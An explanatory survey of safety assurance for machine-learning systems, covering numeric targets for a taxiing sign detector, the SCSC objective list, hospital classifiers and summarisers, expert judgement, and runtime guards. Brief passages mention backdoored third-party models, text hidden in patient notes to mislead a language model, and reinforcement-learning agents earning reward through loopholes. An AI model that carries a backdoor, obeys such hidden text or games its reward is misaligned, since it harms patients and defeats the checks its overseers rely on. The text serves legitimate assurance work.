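Testing requires a target, which should depend on the harm a failure could cause. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to derive one for an aircraft system that uses a camera and a neural network to detect No Entry signs during taxiing. The system alerts the crew if the aircraft approaches a restricted area. The crew are already supposed to look for the signs, so the alert is an extra protection. The safety assessment therefore classifies the alert's loss or malfunction as minor and limits its probability to 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.

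A fault tree, which traces a failure back to its possible causes, gives part of that allowance to signs that the network misses. After an adjustment for the number of signs on an average flight, the limit is 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxiing operations. Pai converts this into a requirement for single images. The system examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If misses in different images are independent, the probability of failure is:

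P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

Here m is the probability of missing the sign in one image, and C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. To meet the limit, m must be at most about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, at which the system would miss about 5 signs in 100,000.

He also calculates that the developers need at least 26,393 independent test images to be 99.9% sure that the measured error is within 0.012 (half the margin between 0.1 and 0.124) of the true error. He calls this figure pessimistic and says that other methods could give a smaller one. A normal approximation, for example, gives about 6,800.

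The weak point is the assumption that the images are independent. Twelve images of one sign in quick succession have the same weather, glare and dirt, so a network that misses the sign in one may miss it in all of them. As with the stop-sign detector, the average can hide this. A network that missed 10% of signs in all their images and detected the rest in every image would meet the requirement of 0.1 per image, but would miss 500 times as many signs as the limit allows.

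The formula also implies that a limit 100 times stricter would only require developers to halve the permitted error per image, from about 12% to 6%. If the images share causes of failure, halving it could be far from enough.

Pai recognises that the images are not independent, but says he assumes independence only to set the requirements, which developers must then verify with realistic sequences of images. This is reasonable as long as they also verify the limit for the complete system. To show a failure rate below 2 in 10,000 from trials without failures alone, they would need about 15,000 independent encounters with signs. The requirement for single images gives developers a target, but they would still need to test the complete system.

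The method also leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic. It assumes that the camera works and that no other objects could be mistaken for the signs. Pai has not yet validated the method, although he explains why he thinks it is sound.

Even so, the method justifies accepting less evidence better than a general claim of low criticality would, because an assessor can trace the limit back to the crew's role as the main protection. The complete system can also brake the aircraft automatically when it detects a sign. Pai leaves that function out of his analysis, and if it were included, the assessor would know to re-examine the minor rating.

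### When cost can count

A numerical target can also lead a team to stop too early. If a system only just meets its target and an afternoon's work would halve its error rate, it is hard to defend not doing that work. British safety practice has long addressed this with the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Engineers keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next improvement is out of proportion to its benefit.

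This principle isn't enough by itself either. A sign detector that misses 1 stop sign in 200 might be the best anyone can build and still be too dangerous for a car that relies on it. A safety case can therefore claim both that the system meets a numerical target at a stated level of confidence and that its developers have reduced the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

The two claims need different evidence. Tests on new, representative data support the numerical target. Records of how the developers chose and improved the model support the claim about practicability. For instance, they might show that the last three rounds of data collection took a month each and barely changed the error rate. Neither kind of evidence can establish the other claim. A good test score, for example, can't show that the developers tried the obvious improvements. Both claims also need monitoring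 after installation, because real use may differ from the tests and cheaper improvements may become available.

With two claims, cost can sometimes justify doing less work, but only once a team has met its target. The team can then decline another study if it shows that the study would cost a great deal and reduce the risk very little. The hospital's 200-person study leaves open whether patients with a positive test need a scan, so the cost of testing another 525 people doesn't justify stopping there. After a 2,000-person study, the hospital could reasonably decline to test another 20,000 people just to narrow its estimate of the false-alarm rate, and spend the money on finding out whether its doctors test only people they already suspect of having the disease.

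## When the generic list must be extended or corrected

Suppose the hospital finds that its doctors mostly test people they already suspect of having the disease. It doesn't need to add an objective on how doctors choose whom to test, because Douthwaite's list already requires practitioners to justify the accuracy of the model's numbers. Justifying them for "patients who take this test at this hospital" requires finding out who those patients are, so the doctors' habit belongs in the hospital's version of that existing objective. Record-keeping for investigators is a gap in the list, because none of Douthwaite's 100 objectives covers it.

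One way to tell a gap from a detail is to write down the evidence that would have exposed the hazard, then look for an objective that calls for it. Matching by topic isn't enough, because a broad objective such as "justify confidence in the model" matches almost anything. A missing objective may also be outside the list's scope. When the Safety Critical Systems Club compared its list with other guidance, it tried to match each element of that guidance or justify leaving it out, given the list's purpose. The Club assumes that its users also follow general safety standards, so a missing objective on electrical wiring is a reason to consult another standard.

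The evidence needed also depends on who will use the new objective. A practitioner adding one for a single system needs only to identify a credible hazard that the existing objectives miss. Before editors add it to the generic list, they should have some sign that other systems share the problem, because every later user will have to deal with the addition.

### What the Club has changed

The change notes in the 2022 edition list one deleted objective, two reworded objectives and no new ones. They also list longer discussions of 14 objectives, including the two reworded ones.

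The working group deleted objective PLT1-3 after experience on projects led it to conclude that the objective was no longer necessary. It also slightly clarified PLT1-2, which now reads "Acceptably safe behaviour for the platform is defined". According to the Safety Critical Systems Club, other objectives under the same heading now cover the purpose of PLT1-3. The number stays in the list, marked as deleted, so a safety case that cites PLT1-4 still refers to the right objective. However, the notes don't include the names of the projects or a description of what happened on them. A list of the evidence that teams had produced for PLT1-3, showing which remaining objective now requires each item, would better support the deletion.

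Another change affects users more, but the notes don't mention it. The Club's 2020 edition (SCSC, 2020) let users argue from evidence that an objective "need not be considered" for their application. The 2022 edition lets them argue only that superficial coverage is enough. A safety case should name the edition it follows, because dropping an objective with a good argument complied with the guidance in 2021 but not a year later.

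The other reworded objective, ARC1-2, originally assumed supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers. It referred to "training, test and verification data", which does not suit reinforcement learning. There, a program called an agent generates its own experience by taking actions in an environment, often a simulated one, and learns from the rewards it receives. The objective now reads "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." This covers the same hazard for both kinds of system, since either can meet inputs it never trained on.

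The working group fitted its other concerns about reinforcement learning into existing objectives:

| Concern | Objective that covers it |
|---|---|
| The agent tries too few actions in too few situations | Data is acquired and controlled appropriately |
| The simulator responds differently from the real world | Data captures the required algorithm behaviour |
| The rewards encourage the wrong behaviour | Algorithm performance is measured objectively |
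| The environment in use differs from the one in training | Adverse effects arising from distribution shift are protected against |

(Distribution shift means that the inputs in use differ in some important way from those in development.)

The objective on measuring performance fits least well, because a team could measure an agent's score perfectly while the agent earned it through a loophole, without doing its job. Exposing this requires comparing the behaviour that earns rewards with the behaviour people want. The Club's discussion warns about such loopholes, both here and under the objective on typical errors, but a practitioner who copied only the headline wording would lose the warning. It would be safer to write the comparison into the system-specific objective.

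### Uniform behaviour in a medical classifier

The working group knowingly left one concern, uniform behaviour across critical situations, for individual applications to add. An invented example shows how a practitioner might add it.

A hospital wants to buy a classifier that examines chest X-rays and alerts staff to a collapsed lung. The supplier has tested it on 1,000 X-rays from patients who had one:

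| Position of patient | Cases | Detected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| In bed | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 925 | 92.5% |

The classifier meets a requirement to detect 90% of cases overall, but it misses 30% of cases among patients who were X-rayed in bed, many of whom are probably too ill to stand. The Safety Critical Systems Club warns that one large class can dominate a poorly chosen performance measure, and that some applications need to consider fairness. A careful team might therefore look at the two groups separately, but the objective on measuring performance sets no minimum for either group. The hospital therefore has good reason to add its own objective: "The classifier detects collapsed lungs reliably in every critical group of patients."

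The hospital would need to define "reliably" as a minimum detection rate for each group. Requiring equal rates instead would be a mistake, because the supplier could comply by making the classifier worse for standing patients. The hospital could, for example, require the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for the detection rate to be at least 85% in every group. Doctors would have to justify the 85% by considering how much harm a missed case does and how soon staff would notice it without the classifier. The hospital would also need to limit false alarms, since a classifier that raised an alert for every X-ray would detect every case.

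The criterion determines how much evidence the hospital needs. If the classifier detects 90 of 100 cases in a group, the interval starts at about 82.6%, which is too low. If it detects 180 of 200, the interval starts at about 85.1%, which is just enough. The hospital should plan for more than 200 cases in each group, because a classifier with a true detection rate of 90% would detect fewer than 180 of 200 nearly half the time. It should also choose the groups before anyone sees the results, so that the supplier can't divide the patients in whatever way makes the classifier look best.

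This work also helps if the classifier is later used at a different hospital. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that statistical learning tends to give up some performance on rare cases to do better on common ones, so the error rate rises if the rare cases become common. The report adds that this often happens when a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital goes to a hospital with very different patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. At a hospital where half the cases were in bed, the classifier in the example would detect 82.5% of cases overall instead of 92.5%. If its true detection rate were at least 85% in each group, it would also be at least 85% in any mix of those groups, though the classifier could still do badly on an untested group.

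### Topics for any programmable technology

A new technology may require changes to the generic list that go beyond wording. In *Generic Assurance Topics for Any Type of Programmable Content*, Ashmore and Sharp (2022) tried to write a list that would still apply as new technologies appeared. They argue that standards written for a specific technology either arrive late or change too often to keep up with it. Their topics are meant to give developers and regulators something to discuss until a proper standard exists.

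They separate the program from its substrate, the physical thing that runs it. For the program, developers have to guard against misunderstood requirements, missing behaviour and unexpected behaviour. Malicious changes are a further concern.

Eight topics concern the substrate. Five cover things that can stop it from behaving as it should: wrong settings, interference inside it, its surroundings, its connections to other equipment, and attacks. The other three cover what can lead developers to expect something the substrate could never do, namely their previous experience, its documentation and their development tools.

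Ashmore and Sharp apply these topics to a neural network on a specialised chip, a quantum computer and a biological computer that calculates through chemical reactions in a mixture. Here are some of the issues they raise:

| Topic | Neural network on a chip | Quantum computer | Biological computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial settings | The chip's configuration | The starting values of the quantum bits | Enough of each chemical, and a clean vessel |
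| Interference | Other software on the same chip | Noise that disturbs the quantum bits | Unintended reactions |
| Surroundings | Active sensors on nearby vehicles | Outside noise | Temperature and pressure |
| Misleading experience | The program may run on an unexpected part of the chip | Programs can't copy quantum bits or use loops | All possible reactions happen at once |

The topics raise issues that an engineer used to ordinary computers could easily miss. In one of the biological examples, a mixture acts as a clock, and a second set of reactions restarts it if it stops. Each restart consumes ingredients, so the number of restarts is limited, which a user might not expect. The Safety Critical Systems Club's objective on preventing hardware misbehaviour from causing incorrect outputs might not prompt anyone to ask whether the hardware can run out.

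Because the topics are so broad, they give little guidance on what to do. Ashmore and Sharp matched all 19 computation objectives from the Club's 2020 edition to their topics, and at least 13 match the single topic "some expected behaviour is not present". A practitioner who had only that topic would have to think of errors in preparing data, unsuitable test environments, poor records for investigators and other problems unaided. Only the two hardware objectives correspond to the eight substrate topics, so the new list adds the most detail on hardware.

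The biological example also fits poorly with the list's basic division. Ashmore and Sharp expect one substrate to support many programs, as a processor does. But in a biological computer the mixture depends on the program, so they acknowledge that each substrate is in effect specific to one program. Developers can still use the topics, but they can't reuse assurance of the substrate as they might for a processor.

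Ashmore and Sharp don't present their topics as a replacement for technology-specific standards, and they say the list needs detailed worked examples before anyone formally recommends it. They also caution against reading too much into the matching between the two lists. Some agreement is to be expected because Ashmore worked on both.

### A general-purpose model in the hospital

The same question about extending a list arises with general-purpose language models, which suppliers train to handle text on almost any subject. If the hospital uses one to summarise patients' notes for doctors, a summary could leave out a dangerous allergy.

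Some of the Club's 2022 guidance applies directly because it already covers models trained by someone else. The Club warns that such a model could contain a backdoor, which makes it misbehave in very specific circumstances and is unlikely to show up in ordinary tests. It advises users to obtain these models from trusted sources and protect them from tampering in transit. Text hidden in a patient's notes to mislead the model would come under the objective on adversarial attempts to disrupt the computation. Another objective covers foreseeable misuse, such as a doctor asking the summarising tool to recommend a dose.

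"Data captures the required algorithm behaviour" is harder to apply. It assumes that the training data defines the task, but the supplier didn't train this model specifically to summarise notes at this hospital, and the hospital's written instructions define much of the task. This resembles the problem with reinforcement learning, so it should be enough to reword the objective as "The training data, instructions and examples together produce the required behaviour." As evidence, doctors could compare a sample of summaries with the original notes and count serious omissions. The sample should include many allergies and drug interactions.

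Updates also fit an existing objective, "Inappropriate or unauthorised adaptations do not occur", because the Club counts changes made after a system enters service as adaptations. But the evidence may be hard to get. If the supplier can replace the model without telling the hospital, last month's tests may have been run on a different model. The hospital would need a contract that keeps the version the same, or at least requires notice of changes, and a set of tests to repeat whenever the model changes.

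On this analysis, a summarising tool needs one objective reworded, none added, and considerably more evidence than the hospital might expect. A model that could also order drugs or change records would need a new analysis, because its errors could cause harm before a doctor read its output.

### Moving a system to a new site

A product can need new safety work at a new site even if the product itself hasn't changed. In *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations*, McDermid and Parsons (2023) consider products such as drones and self-driving shuttles, which may come with a generic safety case and manuals covering a range of expected uses. They think such products are unlikely to have a separate safety case for each site. Much of the adaptation therefore happens through the site's safety management system, meaning the procedures, training and other arrangements an organisation uses to keep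 its work safe.

A remote operator might mistakenly steer a vehicle towards an obstacle, and the vehicle might override the command to avoid a collision. The site needs rules about who has control and what the operator must know before sending a command. Staff also need to know what the vehicle will do where the radio signal drops out. Before they clean or repair it, they must be sure that nobody can turn its autonomous functions back on remotely.

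Some of these procedures depend on functions the product may lack. McDermid and Parsons expect work on the procedures to produce new requirements for the system, such as reporting that its autonomous functions are off or driving to an assembly point in an emergency. They therefore suggest designing the system and the procedures together to some extent.

If trained staff can control a hazard found at a new site with equipment they already have, the site needs a procedure. The Club deliberately left such organisational matters out of its list, leaving them to the safety management system. If the procedure requires the product to do something new, the product needs a new requirement and perhaps a new objective. For the cleaning example, the evidence would include tests showing that the "off" signal is correct even when communications fail, and that no remote command can override it.

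Some hazards appear only with repeated use. If a farm vehicle always takes the same route over rough ground, the route may turn to mud and become impassable. Tests of single journeys on fresh ground could all succeed, so the evidence has to come from monitoring the site over time. McDermid and Parsons recommend a full review of the safety management system after their proposed changes are made, because new procedures may conflict with old ones. They do not report a trial of the changes at a real site.

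A site can also change after deployment. The National Academies point out that a system on a road or in a hospital will eventually encounter something new, such as a new type of vehicle or disease, even if people use the system exactly as intended. The system should detect the change, and engineers should then collect data, retrain the model and adjust the controls. Detection will never be perfect, because a neural network learns only the features it needed in training and may fail to flag a new object that differs in some other way.

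The Safety Critical Systems Club's architecture objectives require that information is available for maintenance and that any changes are appropriate, but none of them requires anyone to make a change. A practitioner could add an objective that the team assesses each confirmed novelty within 30 days and either updates the system or restricts its use. A log of dates and decisions would show whether the team met the deadline, but not whether its decisions were good. If the site's safety management system already sets such a deadline, the new objective would only duplicate it.

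### What an incident can show

After an incident, investigators should check whether it resulted from a flaw in the list or a mistake by the team. If the team neglected an objective or relied on evidence that was too weak, adding an objective would not fix the problem. A new objective helps only if the team could have properly met every existing one without doing the work that would have exposed the cause.

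The prostate cancer program described earlier, which classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the tissue on its map, is a borderline case for adding an objective. The Club's list already requires teams to define and satisfy functional requirements. Testing the map would have been a detail of that objective if the team had set a requirement for the map's accuracy, but the objective would have helped little if nobody had thought to set one. A new objective could require teams to list every output that people rely on and set a limit on its errors. The incident would justify adding this objective for the prostate program. There is also a case for adding it to the generic list, because other systems have several outputs, such as a detector that reports both the type of a sign and its position. A stronger case would need examples of teams that had overlooked one of the outputs.

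A lack of incidents is weak evidence that a list is complete, because incidents can go unnoticed. The Safety Critical Systems Club warns that an autonomous system may cause an accident and come away undamaged, or narrowly avoid one, without anyone realising. It suggests treating problems found during development as incidents, to check that the system records enough to explain them. McDermid and Parsons want sites to preserve the state of the system's software and data, and of the site's own equipment, after an incident. If an automatic update overwrites the model before investigators can copy it, they may never find out whether the list had a gap.

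## How far practitioner judgement can be relied on

All the approaches in the earlier sections leave the practitioner to interpret words like "appropriately", "compelling" or "sufficiently safe". Two hospitals could therefore install the same diagnostic program and both record that they had met the objective "Each algorithm variant is tested appropriately", even if one had run 200 tests and the other 20,000.

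### Why the wording stays open

What counts as safe enough depends on local facts that the writers of a generic list don't have. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a humanoid robot that cares for people in a retirement home and a physically identical one that works in a factory. The hazards and the ways of controlling them differ. A walking speed that is fine among trained workers could be dangerous among frail residents, so a single speed limit would be wrong for at least one of the robots.

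Methods also change quickly. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) reports that the industry has no consensus on which methods are sufficient to evaluate a learned function in a safety-critical setting. The Safety Critical Systems Club (SCSC) expects its objectives, and especially its suggested approaches for meeting them, to change with experience. If it had prescribed particular tests in 2019, practitioners might still be running them after researchers had found better ones.

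The practitioner who decides what "appropriate" means often also has to do the work within a budget, so even an honest one can set the standard too low. The hospital's study of 200 healthy people could seem more than large enough to someone who hadn't worked out which false-alarm rate would change the program's recommendation. A regulator also can't compare two suppliers if each has chosen its own definition of "appropriate".

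### Criteria for compliance

McDermid and colleagues write that generic frameworks for the safety of autonomous systems "generally fall short of objective criteria" for judging compliance, and they name the Club's 2022 list as an example. They make this criticism in part of one sentence and don't say which criteria they would prefer.

Several people who helped to develop AMLAS and SACE concede that their approach isn't precise about the level of evidence a safety case needs either. They think worked examples help people to interpret it. In one example, a team that included none of the AMLAS developers applied the method to automatic braking for pedestrians, which suggests that outsiders can follow it. A second team would have to assess the same braking system separately to find out whether outsiders would reach the same verdict.

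Different people who apply an objective criterion to the same results get the same answer. An example is the earlier criterion for the chest X-ray classifier, that the lower end of the 95% interval must be at least 85% in every group. Two assessors can't disagree about whether 180 detections in 200 cases are enough. But doctors still had to choose the 85%, and somebody had to choose the groups. The criterion moves these judgements to an earlier stage, when people can argue about them without knowing whether the classifier will pass.

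An objective measure can also be the wrong one. McDermid and colleagues doubt the usefulness of the standard levels of autonomy for cars. A car that shares control with its driver has a lower level than one that drives itself, yet it may pose a higher risk, because people find it hard to supervise automation and take over from it. Assessors could therefore agree on a car's level and still ask for too little evidence.

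The Safety Critical Systems Club partly addresses the criticism by requiring users to describe and justify how they interpret such words, a rule it repeats in the catalogue entry for its 2024 edition. For the hospital's false-alarm rate, a user might write: "Appropriate testing means at least 725 healthy people from the population this hospital tests, because a rate below 3.6% would change the recommendation." An assessor can check the calculation and ask where the 725 people came from.

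The assessor still has to decide whether to accept the entry. A stricter assessor might want 99% confidence instead of 95%, which would take about 1,250 people. Assessors have to justify their interpretations, which prevents hidden standards, but their standards can still differ.

### What research on experts suggests

How much this matters depends on how often competent people disagree and how often they are wrong. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) reviews evidence from several disciplines on experts who estimate the risk of major accidents. Rae and Alexander point out that "expert" can mean someone whose qualifications give their opinion extra weight, or someone whose forecasts are especially accurate. Organisations usually choose experts by their qualifications and hope that their forecasts will be accurate.

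The studies that Rae and Alexander discuss have serious flaws. Rowe and Wright reviewed eight that compared experts with lay people, and found recurring problems with how the experts were chosen, how the tasks were designed and how the two groups were matched. None of the eight measured whether the experts' estimates were accurate. However, the experts appeared to disagree with each other, which Rae and Alexander take as a strong sign of inaccuracy, since people who give very different answers to the same question can't all be right. In another study, insurance underwriters judged some risks slightly better than lay people did, but the questions were about population death rates, which are part of an underwriter's job.

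Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special weight only when the causes are local and well understood. A laboratory technician's opinion on whether the hospital's two blood tests make the same errors would deserve that weight. The technician's guess about how often an X-ray classifier would fail at a rural hospital would deserve much less, and the classifier's developers might not guess much better.

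According to the same review, asking several experts helps, but there is no evidence that elaborate ways of processing their answers work better than simple ones. Simple averages can also go badly wrong. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) compared experts' forecasts with outcomes and found that the percentage errors had very fat tails, meaning that enormous errors were much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and four experts get it right but a fifth says 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 480, roughly 20 times too high, whereas the median is correct.

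This evidence is about estimating quantities. Reviewing a safety argument is a different task, and people may do better at it because they can reread the reasoning and check the calculations. To test this directly, researchers could plant some flaws in a safety case, give it to several assessors, and compare their separate verdicts. The planted flaws are important because assessors with the same training might all miss the same problem and still agree.

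The researchers would also have to account for chance when measuring agreement. Suppose two assessors examine the same 100 entries, each rejects 10, and their verdicts match on 84. If each had picked 10 entries to reject at random, their verdicts would still have matched on about 82. Of the 18 entries that at least one of them rejected, both rejected only 2.

### Putting numbers on an argument

Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, try to make such verdicts more systematic. An expert gives each basic part of an argument one of four decisions, from "acceptable" to "rejectable", and one of six levels of confidence, from "lack of confidence" to "for sure". Software then combines these ratings, from the evidence up to the top claim.

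The method uses two numbers for each statement. Belief is the support that the evidence gives it directly, and plausibility is the most that belief could reach if new evidence were favourable. Confidence is then:

confidence = belief + 1 − plausibility

If belief is 0.6 and plausibility is 0.9, confidence is 0.7. The 0.3 gap between belief and plausibility represents what the expert doesn't know. An ordinary probability doesn't show this, because 50% could mean either strong evidence that something happens half the time or no evidence at all.

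How the ratings combine depends on the argument. Losing one supporting claim can destroy a conclusion that needs all of them, but only weakens the conclusion if each claim supports just part of it. The expert therefore has to rate both the claims and the reasoning that joins them, which Adelard's templates put into side claims.

Cyra and Górski ran experiments to calibrate and validate the method. But *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* points out that a combined score needs reliable ratings, and the ratings are subjective. An assessor should probably use the scores to find where two reviewers disagree, and give less weight to the final figure.

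### A stronger doubt about learned parts

Better criteria and more careful reviewers could make judgements more consistent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, doubt that anyone can have good enough grounds for high confidence in a learned component, however consistent the reviewers are. They revised the report in June 2025. (Robin Bloomfield also co-wrote Adelard's templates.)

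Their argument starts from the limits of testing. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about 50%. A simple calculation that treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand gives this chance for any further period of *m* hours:

P(no failure in the next *m* hours) = *n* / (*n* + *m*)

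For a period ten times as long as the test, the chance is 1 in 11.

Test results can support longer predictions when engineers also understand the design. If engineers have examined how a system works and are 95% confident that it has no faults, Bloomfield and Rushby say that *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely. A manufacturer that needs confidence for the first 100,000 hours of use could therefore test for 10,000 hours, which would take about six weeks with ten copies of the system. A first year without failure then supports confidence for the second, and so on. As with other test results, this holds only while the system and its environment stay much the same.

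For traditional software, the 95% comes from requirements, specifications and code that people can follow. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is currently infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at the model by experiment and nobody understands in enough detail how it works internally. Without that understanding, engineers lose the tenfold advantage.

They therefore want to rely less on the learned part and more on simpler systems that check it during use, which they call guards. Engineers have long treated bought-in software of uncertain quality in much the same way. If the hospital uses a learned model to order drugs, a guard could be a short conventional program that blocks any dose above a limit for the patient's weight. An engineer can read every line of it, and a pharmacist can check the limits.

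A guard works only if somebody has defined what it should block. A guard that enforces a dose limit would allow a lower dose that is dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys, unless somebody had written a rule for such patients.

Some guards also need machine learning themselves. A self-driving car can't keep a safe distance from other vehicles without detecting them. In the hospital, a simple program could check that a summary of a patient's notes includes every allergy listed in the patient's record. But the guard would probably need its own language model to find an allergy that a nurse had mentioned only in free text. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this difficulty and suggest several layers of guards, each simpler than the last or different in design, with conventional software at the end. They also suggest confining a learned guard to narrow operating conditions.

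### What this means for the objectives

Bloomfield and Rushby's argument implies that, for a highly critical system, meeting every objective about data and training would not be enough to justify a claim that dangerous failures are extremely rare. Engineers would need to put more work into the surrounding system, which the Club covers in its architecture objectives on tolerating bad inputs and wrong outputs.

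The objectives for the learned part would still be worth meeting. A system whose guard blocks half of all drug orders is useless, so the model has to be fairly good. Engineers also need to know how the model tends to fail before they can design a guard to catch those failures.

Suppose the hospital will accept one dangerous dose in a million orders. If the guard misses 1 in 1,000 of the dangerous orders the model produces, the model may produce one dangerous order in every 1,000. About 3,000 independent, representative trials without a dangerous order would support that rate at 95% confidence, which is realistic. Without the guard, the model would have to meet the one-in-a-million limit itself, and supporting that would take about three million such trials. The guard's miss rate also needs evidence, based on the kinds of mistakes the model actually makes.

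The main disagreement is over how much credit the learned component deserves. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum. At one end, engineers give no credit to careful training and testing of the model and rely entirely on guards. At the other, they treat that work as full assurance. AMLAS is closer to the second end, although it allows weaker requirements for a component that has a backup. A practitioner can make the choice explicit by recording the failure rates assumed in the safety case for the model and for each guard.

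The doubt is much weaker for the hospital's original program, because a doctor can understand all three of its stored numbers. The objectives on the accuracy of the prior and the meaning of the arrow therefore lead to the kind of understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby want. A network with hundreds of probabilities is harder to understand, and a large neural network is much harder. Douthwaite's more detailed objectives may deserve more credit when applied to Bayesian networks than similar objectives would when applied to neural networks.

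### Independent review

Using a guard still requires judgement, because people decide what it should block and how often it may fail. Reviewers need to see the reasons for these decisions, including why the team chose not to use any particular technique. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes a useful format, which Hawkins and others proposed in 2011. The practitioner writes a separate argument for confidence wherever the safety case relies on an assumption about its context, an item of evidence or a step of reasoning. Each argument gives its grounds, lists the remaining doubts and explains why they are too small to matter.

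The article also adapts a scale of uncertainty that helps to show where reviewers should spend their time. Applied to the hospital program, it looks like this:

| Level | What is uncertain | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the world itself | Whether a patient with a 15% probability has the disease |
| 2 | The precision of an estimate | Whether the prior is nearer 0.8% or 1.2% |
| 3 | The completeness of the evidence | Whether the audit included the right patients |
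| 4 | How things are related | Whether the two blood tests share their errors |

Assessors can use statistics for the first two levels, but judgement matters more at the third and especially the fourth, where a larger sample may not help. An assessor who checks only confidence intervals will miss the questions that most need a second opinion.

Assessors should also form their opinions separately. Suppose each of two assessors misses a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it 9% of the time. But if the second reads the first one's report beforehand and accepts its verdict in half of all cases, both miss the flaw about 20% of the time. Hiring people from different backgrounds also makes them less likely to share the same mistakes. Following Rae and Alexander's conclusion, at least one assessor should know the local causes well, so the hospital might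 choose a laboratory specialist as well as a safety engineer.

Even good assessors mostly react to the material they are given, so somebody should also look for counter-arguments, such as the defeaters in Adelard's templates. Adelard sought counter-arguments to its own work by publishing an interim version of *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) and inviting comments. Structured methods of hazard analysis can help too. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied one such method to a system that monitors prescription drugs and to a face recognition system used in criminal justice. In both systems, Jatho and colleagues found previously unrecognised hazards arising from the way people and organisations used them.

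### Revision after deployment

These safeguards don't remove all the uncertainty. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) compare the assurance of autonomous AI systems with that of conventional safety-critical ones. They say that several extensions to current methods, used together, may help reduce the gaps. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* concludes that engineers must keep refining the safety argument after deployment to address both remaining doubts and new ones.

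Commercial aviation has worked like this for decades. Airlines and manufacturers report incidents, investigators look for causes, and regulators can order repairs or ground a fleet, as the US regulator did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-term safety, even if aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

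However, relying on revision means that the first people to use a system face a higher risk than later users, because there is less experience to support confidence in it. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is ethically acceptable as long as the risk is tolerable from the start. They don't think learning from failures can be the main protection where a single failure would be irreversible or disastrous for society.

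Revising a judgement also depends on finding out that it was wrong, which a hospital could easily fail to do. Its program sends people home after a positive test because it estimates their probability of disease at 15%, so about 30 in every 200 of them should turn out to have the disease. If 50 in 200 did, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the hospital would have to reconsider its judgements about the prior probability, the test and the cut-off. But it will learn of these cases only if somebody follows up the patients it sent home.
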